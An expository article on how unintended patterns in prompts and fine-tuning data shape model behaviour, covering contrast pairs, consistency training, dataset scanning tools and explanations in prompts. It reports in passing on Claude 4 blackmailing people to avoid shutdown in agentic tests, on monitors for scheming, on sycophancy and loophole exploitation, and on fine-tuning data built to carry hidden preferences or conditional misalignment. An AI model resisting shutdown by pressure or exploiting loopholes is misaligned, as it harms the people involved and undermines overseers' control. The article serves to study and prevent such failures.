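Covering every combination quickly becomes impractical. With *k* incidental features that each take two values, a full set needs 2^(*k*+1) cases, which is 2,048 for ten features. Larger sets can instead vary format, topic and length independently, for example by a coin toss for each. If the coin decides whether a request is long or short regardless of the right response, length will match the response perfectly, in one direction or the other, in about one of every 128 sets of eight cases and one of every 524,000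 sets of 20. Weaker correlations will be much more common, and finding them in a large dataset is a separate task.

The cases in the right-hand column are easy to leave out, because the author is thinking about when the model should ask. Without them, the model has to rely on its general sense of what examples tend to have in common. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied this in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They showed each model four members of a category, such as four sports, and measured how the preceding words changed its internal representation of the last one. A single linear transformation, applied to the average of the four words, predicted much of the change that did not depend on word order. It worked even for categories the researchers had not used to fit it. A more flexible method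 that could adapt to each list did about as well at best. The models therefore seem to reuse a learned sense of which features usually matter rather than work it out for each list. That sense will often be right, but an author who wants an unusual distinction needs to show cases on both sides of it.

Contrast pairs are a convenient way to write such cases. For example, the model asks for the date when a request for a party invitation leaves it out, and writes the invitation when the request includes it. Everything else stays the same, so only the date can explain the different responses. A second kind of pair changes an incidental feature and keeps the response the same. The undated request could be written as a paragraph and then as a bulleted list, with the model asking for the date both times. Authors can also leave some pairs out of the examples and use them as tests.

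*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies both kinds of pair to reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. In some pairs, one answer is better in a single respect that matters and is labeled as better. In others, the answers differ only in respects that should not affect the score, and the pair is labeled a tie. The paper also points out that changing the feature that matters can change others along with it. Adding a date to the invitation request makes it longer. If the author does this in every pair, the complete requests will always be longer, and length will again predict the response. The author can prevent this by adding an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the color of the envelopes, to the undated version.

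### Changing the setting in safety training

A feature can go unnoticed because it is the same in every example. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmless behavior were user chats without tools. In tests where it worked as an agent, the model sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training, which hadn't taught the model how to behave in such situations.

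One of their experiments changed only the setting of the training conversations. They started with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and a set of environments in which users made harmful requests or tried to get around the model's safeguards. The topics were diverse, but most conversations had no system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or only a short, simple one. The researchers left the users' messages unchanged and added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and there was always a person in the conversation.

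The researchers then tested the models on scenarios that tempted an autonomous agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Mixing in the altered environments made the model improve on these tests a little faster during training, and the difference was significant. The result is encouraging because the added environments still differed greatly from the tests. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

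For the restaurant example, this suggests placing some requests in a long conversation, some under a detailed system prompt, and some where the model has a calendar or a booking tool. The right response should still depend on what information is missing. If the calendar contains the date of the party, the model should look it up instead of asking the user.

More variety doesn't always improve results in unfamiliar situations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which monitor other models for harmful or misaligned behavior. Training them on more diverse safety data consistently improved their detection of scheming, but for some other kinds of failure it made no difference or made detection worse. Variety helps when it breaks a correlation the model would otherwise rely on, and a developer may not know which correlation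 that is.

### Features that nobody varied

Variation protects only against the features that vary. The training by Wang, Zhao and colleagues made Qwen3-4B more resistant to two kinds of cue that it had not seen in training. The share of its answers that stayed the same rose from 40.6% to 79.7% when the researchers added misleading irrelevant information, and from 68.5% to 72.9% when they added a false appeal to authority. But when they reordered the options so that the right one came second, the share fell slightly, from 38.6% to 36.4%. The model had learned to discount several kinds of misleading text but still depended on position, which the training had not addressed. The researchers note that balancing one cue does not guarantee that the data is free of other shortcuts.

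An author can reduce the risk by having other people write some of the cases, or by taking them from real requests, since these will differ in ways the author would not think of. But any feature common to all the sources will remain. For example, if every request is in English, varying their length or topic will not show the model how to handle one in Polish.

### Training for the same answer every time

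Consistency training automates part of this work by training a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt, such as one with a misleading hint and one without. In a common form of the method, the model first answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the altered one, so nobody has to write the correct response. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. The method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which is not always possible. For example, a list of options has to be in some order, and any order may bias the answer.

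The method also assumes that the added text should never affect the answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this assumption using text that is sometimes helpful. They trained two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four methods, which matched the model's written answers, its internal activations, its attention patterns or how often it chose the suggested option. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but on questions the models got wrong without help, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

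This follows from the training objective, which a model can fully satisfy by ignoring every hint. About 80% of the hints in training were also wrong. The researchers tried making the training targets depend on whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint. They consider the reinforcement learning of Wang, Zhao and colleagues more promising, because it rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong.

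The effect also depended on the hint's position. Every hint in training came before the question. When the researchers moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. Putting the training hints in four different positions made one of the other methods work on hints at the end as well, as the principle of variation would predict. But in the larger model, this halved the method's effect on hints at the start, and neither model became better at telling good hints from bad.

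In the restaurant example, consistency training would suit a change that should never matter, such as whether the user writes "Friday" or "Fri". It would be a mistake to use it on a passing remark like "it's just the two of us", which gives the party size the restaurant needs. A model trained to ignore that remark would ask for the number anyway.

Consistency training can also reinforce a fault a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models usually became less likely to exploit loopholes in a task or to show the broad harmful tendencies that can follow from training on bad advice on a narrow topic. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, usually became more common, and decreased in only 25% of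 174 runs across all the methods.

To test the problem that variation is meant to solve, the researchers also trained models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of a feature such as ambiance correlated with particular ratings, then reversed the correlation in the test. Consistency training reduced the models' reliance on this correlation in only half of 173 runs, so it had no systematic effect. Making a model's answers agree with each other doesn't help if the same shortcut produced all of them.

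Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier successes to the models' starting points. An ordinary model usually answers the plain prompt well, so training it to repeat that answer helps. Their sycophantic models often answered even the plain prompt badly. In instruction-trained Llama models, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero, compared with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the versions without instruction training. A model that has learned to ask a question about every request would have the same problem. It would answer the plain request with a needless question, and consistency training would teach it to ask that question however the user phrased the request.

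## Checking a set of examples for patterns nobody intended

An author can vary the features of a few dozen demonstrations by hand and check them by reading. Fine-tuning sets often contain thousands of examples, usually written by another model, and nobody reads them all. Even a careful reader could miss a problem that only shows up across many examples. For instance, it is normal for a reply to open with sympathy for the user, but if a quarter of the replies do, the model is likely to pick up the habit.

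In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was trying to teach Gemini 3 Flash a value they called "appropriate agency", using examples in which the model asked about an underspecified question. Each example was reasonable by itself, but together they led the model to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?"

### How "if X then Y" becomes "always do Y"

The team attributes such failures to how training works. Suppose an author wants the model to learn "if *X* then *Y*", where *Y* is a trait and *X* is a situation in which it naturally appears. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the demonstrated responses. If too many examples have the form "if *X* then *Y*", the model can reduce its loss by learning "always do *Y*".

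A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model only has to choose between asking and answering, and a share *q* of the demonstrations end in a question. A model that ignores the request does best by asking with probability *q*, and its average loss is then

−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

When half of the demonstrations end in a question, a model that ignores the request has a loss of 0.69. Checking for a missing fact can reduce the loss to zero, so training pushes the model toward checking. When 95% end in a question, ignoring the request already gives a loss of 0.20, so checking reduces the loss by much less. At 100%, the loss is zero either way, and nothing in the training favors the intended principle over "always ask".

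A pattern can also grow from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to favor outputs with such creatures. The habit then spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own outputs as fine-tuning data can reinforce such a habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

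### Scan, cluster and count

After the clarification failure, Google DeepMind's team built a procedure that runs on every newly generated dataset. It has three steps:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the recurring patterns in each batch, whether in structure, rhetoric or behavior.
2. **Cluster.** The procedure merges duplicates across the lists and keeps only patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
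3. **Count.** Each remaining pattern becomes the criterion for an automated rater, a language model that checks a larger sample of the data for it. The rater uses a broad threshold, for examples where the pattern is loosely present, and a strict one, for examples where it is unmistakable.

A scan of the clarification data would presumably have listed "the reply asks the user a question", with a count close to 100%. The team used the procedure to investigate why a model had become worse at a test in which it plays a therapist and a simulated client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. Too many training examples began by validating the user's emotions, and the team suspected that this led the model to accept whatever the user said next.

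To test the suspicion, the researchers chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: opening the reply with a direct verdict on the user's premise, and opening it with emotional validation. For each pattern, they removed the examples containing it and trained a new model on the rest. Opening verdicts fell from 52% to 41%, and emotionally validating openings fell from 26% to 20%. On the delusion score, both new models did about as well as the one trained on the full set, and all three did much better than a model with no synthetic data.

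The result is evidence against the team's suspicion. It also shows how an evaluation can miss a learned pattern. Going by the delusion score alone, someone would have thought the three models had learned the same thing, although they opened their replies differently. A scan of the data can find habits that an evaluation's designers didn't think to measure, and can do so before anyone pays for the training. Both drops were modest, which suggests that the models also got these habits from somewhere else, such as the rest of the training data.

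### What a scan can miss

The first step is the least reliable. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They asked a language model to list correlations, and whether it found the planted ones depended on the order of the texts.

Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, most of which have a recognizable meaning. The researchers record which features each text activates, then look for pairs that often occur together although their descriptions have little in common. This method recovered the planted combinations. It also found a strange combination that the language-model scan had missed, in the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open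 model from the research institute Ai2. Mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt often occurred with "hope" in the response. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data.

A pattern in the data may also have no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examine MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but this alone doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on the word. To find out, they had a language model edit texts to remove a pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. If the classifier then gave the associated label a lower probability, it had been using the pattern. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and the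 similar RoBERTa used six. On movie reviews, neither the data's patterns nor correcting for them made any real difference. The models were small classifiers, but an author can apply the same test to a chat model by editing a suspicious feature out of a prompt and comparing the replies.

Some training examples influence a model in ways that reading them cannot reveal. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training sets built to carry a hidden preference, from which people and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to it. After training on one of these sets, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Neither keyword searches nor a check by GPT-4o predicted the change. The researchers' own method averages the model's internal representations of the examples and adds that average to the model's internal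 activity while it answers test questions. This method correctly predicted a rise, but only to 22.0%. For a preference for New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training lowered the figure to 3.4%. Training a model and testing it is still the only dependable way to check for influences of this kind.

### Tracing odd behavior back to the data

Sometimes a strange answer is the first sign of an unintended pattern in a model's training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) reported that when a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", the model called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It evidently knew the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers attribute such failures to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks. Each chunk demonstrates one behavior,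 and the model may learn to produce that behavior in response to an incidental feature of the chunk, such as its formatting or vocabulary.

They built one tool to find these failures and another to trace them. The first, SURF, starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It randomly selects up to five prompt attributes from a long list ("the query is in Russian", "the query is about cars") and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. A second model scores the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely to be selected in the next round. The search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds.

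SURF found failures in all the models tested, which included Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. For Haiku 4.5, 52% of the final prompts produced an unwarranted contradiction and 100% an unwarranted refusal. For the larger Opus 4.5, the figures were 9% and 1%. Because SURF searches for failures, these figures are weak evidence of how often users would see one. But many failures persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts.

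The second tool, TURF, requires access to the training data. A language model first describes every training prompt with ten short attributes and every response with another ten, and the tool sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad response, it does the following:

1. It describes the response and picks out the attributes most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
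2. It finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes appear most often with those responses.
4. It names the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count as the likely trigger.

The researchers used TURF on Tülu 3, whose training data is all public. The model sometimes wrote code when a user merely phrased a request in formal language. The trigger, highly formal vocabulary, had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

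In another case, Tülu 3 claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' language models. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts teach the model who made it, but they were enough to cause this error. A scan that samples the data could easily miss such a small group.

Some of these habits also made the model less accurate. One mathematics dataset often used LaTeX, a typesetting notation, in its prompts and sympy, a Python tool, in its responses. Tülu 3 has no access to sympy and can make up the tool's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more and got fewer answers right. When they put logic questions into the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

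To show that the data causes such habits, the researchers tested a sentence that Jiang and colleagues had also found, "I hope it is correct". It appears in 93% of the responses to two-part mathematics problems in the Tülu 3 data, or more than 100,000 examples. The researchers trained models on different numbers of these examples, mixed with different numbers of similar ones from which they had deleted the sentence. The models used the sentence more often as the number of examples containing it grew, and adding examples without it made them use it less. When no examples contained it, the models never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The models had learned roughly how often the sentence appears in their data, as the loss calculation above would predict.

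Jiang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 also used the sentence outside mathematics, in answers to some coding questions, particularly ones with several parts and a character in the story. Murray and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning strengthened some such habits and weakened others but did not remove them, and that versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had them. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

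### Removing a pattern without naming it

These tools need either a readable pattern or a known failure. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a method that needs neither because it works from changes in the weights. If every example shares an incidental feature, each one pushes the weights in the same direction, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The common push should therefore make up the largest part of the total change.

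The method has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, using LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices at many sites in the network. At each site, the developer then finds the strongest single direction of the total change Δ*W*, given by two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1. Finally, the developer discards the trained model and starts again, this time removing from each gradient *g* the part that lies along that direction:

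*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already represented along this direction, but the new training adds almost nothing to it. The researchers also prove how close *u* and *v* come to the true directions of the incidental feature, *u*ₛ and *v*ₛ:

|*u*ᵀ*u*ₛ| · |*v*ᵀ*v*ₛ| ≥ 1 − 2‖*μ*‖ / (*a*√*r*) − O(*τ* / (*a*√*N*)).

A value of 1 is a perfect match. Here *a* is the average strength of the feature's push, ‖*μ*‖ is the strength of the task's average push, *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads, *τ* bounds the variation between examples, and *N* is the number of examples. Adding examples shrinks only the last term. The middle term is small only if the feature is strong and the task is varied.

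The researchers tested GRASP on three datasets. Two cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The third is financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning.

| Training data | Unwanted effect on other topics | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
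| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Reddit financial advice | Right-leaning answers (33.6% before training) | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The percentages of misaligned answers leave out incoherent ones. With those included, the rate was 59.1% after ordinary training on insecure code and still 0.0% with GRASP. The task scores for the first two datasets measure how well the model learned the narrow bad behavior, which the researchers wanted to preserve to see whether GRASP removed only the broader effect. The financial result is less impressive than it looks because the model scored 1.69 before any training, so GRASP limited the damage from training but didn't prevent it.

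The researchers chose datasets that plausibly meet the method's assumptions, but many others will not. A habit the model already has, such as opening with sympathy, may produce too weak a push to stand out. If the task is narrow, the strongest direction may be the task itself. In the clarification data, every example had the model ask a question, so GRASP would probably have removed the intended lesson along with the excess. The researchers advise inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, which brings back some of the human judgment the method was meant to avoid. The method also requires training the model twice.

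### What to do with a pattern once it is found

Besides declaring the pattern in the training prompts, a developer can delete or rewrite the examples that contain it, balance them with counterexamples, or mix in ordinary data.

Deleting examples is simple and works when they are the only source of a habit, as with "I hope it is correct", but habits often have other sources. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, filtered the fine-tuning data of OLMo, another open model, to remove habits such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Most of the habits hardly changed. The researchers tried many standard methods of choosing which examples to remove, and for most habits none worked better than removing examples at random.

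Deleting examples also discards whatever else they taught, and a crude filter removes good ones. When OpenAI searched its data for other overused creatures, most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company filtered out creature words and removed the reward that had favored them, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress the habit.

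Rewriting keeps the lesson and changes only the pattern. It costs more because a capable model has to revise each example, and that model can introduce patterns of its own. Google DeepMind's team recommends saving the most expensive model for this stage and having it rewrite responses from scratch. The team also gave the rewriting model a list of patterns to avoid. One was the "conversion arc", in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right, which was common in the training documents. The team expects other models to need different lists, so an author should scan the rewritten data again.

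Adding counterexamples changes which response a pattern predicts. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, to teach the model to reject them. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues reduced these denials by removing the false-premise questions or by adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models still rejected over 90% of false premises in every case. Adding counterexamples is the better choice for an author who wants to keep the original examples, but the author has to know what triggers the unwanted behavior. For the clarification data, the author would add complete requests of many kinds, not only sums, with direct answers.

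Adding ordinary data is the easiest remedy, since a developer usually has plenty of it and doesn't need to know the trigger. Google DeepMind's team mixed its synthetic examples with the model's standard fine-tuning data. This helped preserve abilities that the synthetic examples did not exercise, such as using tools, and was much less likely to cause strange behavior than training on the synthetic examples alone after standard fine-tuning.

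Mixing may hide an unwanted habit instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers found the same when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even when trained on 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when trained on only 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations afterward did not fully remove the effect either.

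Needless questions do far less harm than poison in a recipe, but the habit of asking them could persist in the same way. A model trained on incomplete bookings and a lot of ordinary chat might answer "What is 1+1?" correctly and still ask for more details about a complete booking. The author would find this only by testing complete requests that closely resemble the original examples.

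## Adding explanations to examples in a prompt

Even a balanced and carefully checked set of demonstrations leaves the model to infer why each response is right. In a prompt, the author can add the reason to each demonstration. For example, if the response to "Book me a table for Friday" is a clarifying question, the author can explain that the request left out the party size. This gives the model evidence against the rules "ask if the request is short" and "ask if it concerns a booking" without another demonstration.

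The reason can follow the response as an explanation or precede it as worked reasoning. The table shows both forms for two requests, one of which needs no question.

| Request | Explanation after the answer | Worked reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a table for Friday" | "For how many people?" This is a question because the restaurant needs the party size, which the user left out. | The restaurant needs a day and a party size. The user gave only the day. "For how many people?" |
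| "How many days are there in June?" | "30." This is an answer because the user left out nothing that matters. | The number of days depends only on the month, which the user named. "30." |

Placement matters because a language model produces text in order, so each word can depend only on what comes before it. Let *D* be the demonstrations with their explanations, *x* a new request and *y* the model's reply. If the explanations come after the answers, the model chooses its reply with probability

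*P*(*y* | *D*, *x*).

The explanations in *D* can still influence the reply, but any explanation the model writes for its own reply comes too late to change it. If worked reasoning comes first, the model imitates that format and writes some reasoning *r* about the new request before replying. The probability of producing both is

*P*(*r* | *D*, *x*) · *P*(*y* | *D*, *x*, *r*).

Worked reasoning therefore both explains the examples and gets the model to reason about the new request before answering. A gain in accuracy could come from either effect, which makes many of the experiments hard to interpret.

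### The first results

In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote explanations for questions from 40 difficult tasks, placed them after the answers, and tested models of up to 280 billion parameters. The explanations worked better than control texts that matched them superficially but did not explain the example. This suggests that the link between an example and its explanation helped, and not just the extra text.

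In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, adding explanations to the examples in a prompt helped only large models, and the average gain was small. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) describes that gain as marginal even at 280 billion parameters. The gain was substantially larger when Lampinen and colleagues hand-tuned the explanations, keeping the wording that worked best on a small validation set. An author who writes one explanation per example and never tests it should therefore expect little improvement.

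*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared the two placements on three tasks. The first was a synthetic puzzle with statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by a question about who hangs out with a student. The second required combining facts from two paragraphs while ignoring two misleading ones. The third was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the four models. InstructGPT is an early instruction-trained version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 is a later version, which Si and colleagues also tested.

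| Model | Task | No explanations | Explanation after | Reasoning before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Puzzle | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT | Paragraphs | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT | Sentence pairs | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Puzzle | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Paragraphs | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Sentence pairs | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

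Worked reasoning helped text-davinci-002 on every task, while explanations placed after the answer helped it only on the puzzle. The effects on the other models were small or inconsistent. Worked reasoning lowered the puzzle score of OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, from 40.5% to 29.6%. Ye and Durrett note that earlier studies had found large gains on tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding integers. The tasks Ye and Durrett used required careful reading, as does deciding whether a booking request lacks a needed fact.

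The models' explanations often misstated the text they were given. On the puzzle, when InstructGPT explained its answer afterward, 95.2% of its explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% matched the given statements. When it reasoned first, 72.8% matched. The corresponding figures for text-davinci-002 were higher, at 83.2% and 91.6%. In the restaurant example, a model might justify a needless question by claiming that a request for "a table for four" doesn't give the party size. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has applied the intended principle.

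These mistakes can still be useful for catching wrong answers. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each puzzle until they reached one whose explanation matched the statements. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check was easy to automate because the puzzle's sentences follow a fixed pattern, which real requests do not.

### Newer models

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) reports a broader comparison of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets. Each prompt had six demonstrations, chosen from questions the model had answered wrongly without demonstrations. The explanations came before the answers. Some were written by people, some by the tested model, and some by an outside model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini.

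The benefit depended heavily on the task. Explanations by GPT-4o-mini raised the four models' average accuracy from 58.7% to 80.1% on recognizing sarcasm and from 67.1% to 90.0% on evaluating logical expressions such as "not True or False". On common-sense questions, accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 79.9%, and on sentence pairs it fell from 72.4% to 70.1%.

Reasoning before answering probably accounts for much of the large gains. When given no demonstrations, only an instruction to think step by step, the models scored 75.2% on sarcasm and 80.6% on logical expressions. On school mathematics problems, they scored 80.9% with the instruction alone and 76.8% with GPT-4o-mini's explanations.

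Only the common-sense and sentence-pair datasets came with human explanations, and these did not help much either. With them, accuracy was 77.3% on the common-sense questions, slightly lower than with no explanations, and 72.6% on the sentence pairs, about the same as with none. Explanations by o3-mini lowered the sentence-pair score to 60.8%. The comparison may be unfair to the outside writers, because their instructions for this dataset forbade any hint of the right label. Explanations that the tested models wrote for themselves were less dependable overall. On sarcasm, accuracy with them was 55.6%, lower than without explanations.

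*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) compared the effect of explained examples with that of reasoning in general, using GPT-4o. On three sets of sentence pairs built to be difficult for models, accuracy averaged 64.4% with eight plain demonstrations, 68.2% with an explanation for each demonstration, and 68.8% with plain demonstrations and an instruction to think step by step. Explaining each demonstration therefore improved accuracy no more than the instruction did.

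A different kind of explanation, in which each demonstration gave a reason for every possible label and then the right choice, raised accuracy to 70.9%. Telling GPT-4o to consider every label, without showing it how, gave 68.5%, because the model often wrote generic reasoning instead. Giving a reason for every label requires a fixed set of possible responses, such as asking or proceeding. For the restaurant example, the author could write that the user named a day, which is a reason to proceed, but that the restaurant needs the party size, which is a stronger reason to ask.

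Adding explanations can lower accuracy on inputs similar to the examples. On a paraphrase task, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 70.9% on sentence pairs unlike the examples but fell from 83.7% to 78.9% on pairs like them.

Worked examples may matter less as models improve. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), they mainly show strong recent models what format to use, while weaker models still gain from the intermediate steps. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues found that adding more worked examples consistently lowered the accuracy of models trained to reason at length before answering, even when the examples were high-quality solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy improved when the model first turned the examples into general insights.

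These studies used problems with a correct answer that a strong model can often find without help. A model can't work out an author's policy on when to ask a question by reasoning alone, because the policy depends on how much inconvenience the author will accept. Explanations could still help a strong model follow such a policy, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Content or mere presence

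If a model uses the content of an explanation, giving it the wrong explanation should lower its accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues tested this by keeping the six demonstrations and swapping the explanations within each dataset. The table shows average accuracy across the four models, in percent. The figures for swapped explanations are the scores with matching explanations minus the drops reported in the paper.

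| Task | No explanations | GPT-4o-mini, matching | GPT-4o-mini, swapped | o3-mini, matching | o3-mini, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
| Sarcasm | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Logical expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Causal judgment | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
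| Mathematics | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 71.3 | 76.0 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 69.4 |

Swapped explanations were worse than none on average, so the models were responding to more than the extra text. Explanations from a different dataset, such as comments on sarcasm attached to logical expressions, also led to lower accuracy than matching ones on all six tasks, by 2.9 to 11.3 points.

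Sarcasm is an exception, since most of the gain remained after the explanations were swapped. Scores were then close to the 75.2% that the models reached when told to think step by step. Even an explanation of the wrong sentence seems to have been enough to make them reason before answering.

However, swapping may do harm simply because a swapped explanation often contradicts the answer it accompanies. In one of the prompts, the explanation concluded that an expression was false, but the answer marked it as true. Six such examples show the model that the answer need not follow from the reasoning, and a model that imitates them will make mistakes. The swaps therefore show that models are sensitive to the content of explanations, but not that a correct explanation teaches them the rule behind the examples.

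Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to label sentence pairs with the help of explanations written by GPT-3, and found that the content of the explanations hardly mattered. Explanations for the neutral label often contained the phrase "not know". When the researchers changed the nouns and verbs so that the explanations no longer related to the sentences, but kept such phrases, the classifier still made the same predictions. A prompted model could pick up a similar cue if every explanation for a question used the word "missing".

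### Accuracy and the rule that the model learned

Most of these studies measure accuracy rather than which rule the model learned. A model can become more accurate by reading more carefully while still following an unintended interpretation of the examples wherever that interpretation gives the right answer.

In their steering experiments, Si and colleagues came closest to a direct test by measuring which of two rules a model followed when explanations named one of them. When the explanations named the source of the text (government documents or fiction), text-davinci-002 labeled 76.4% of the test sentence pairs by that feature, up from 28.7%. The share rose from 27.3% to 53.8% for the relative length of the two sentences, but only from 39.2% to 42.3% for word overlap. In the original GPT-3, explanations that named word overlap reduced the model's use of it from 69.5% to 50.0%.

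An explanation can therefore change the rule the model follows, but naming a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. All of these explanations came before the label, so the experiment didn't test explanations placed after it. The experiment also had no control texts like those Lampinen and colleagues used.

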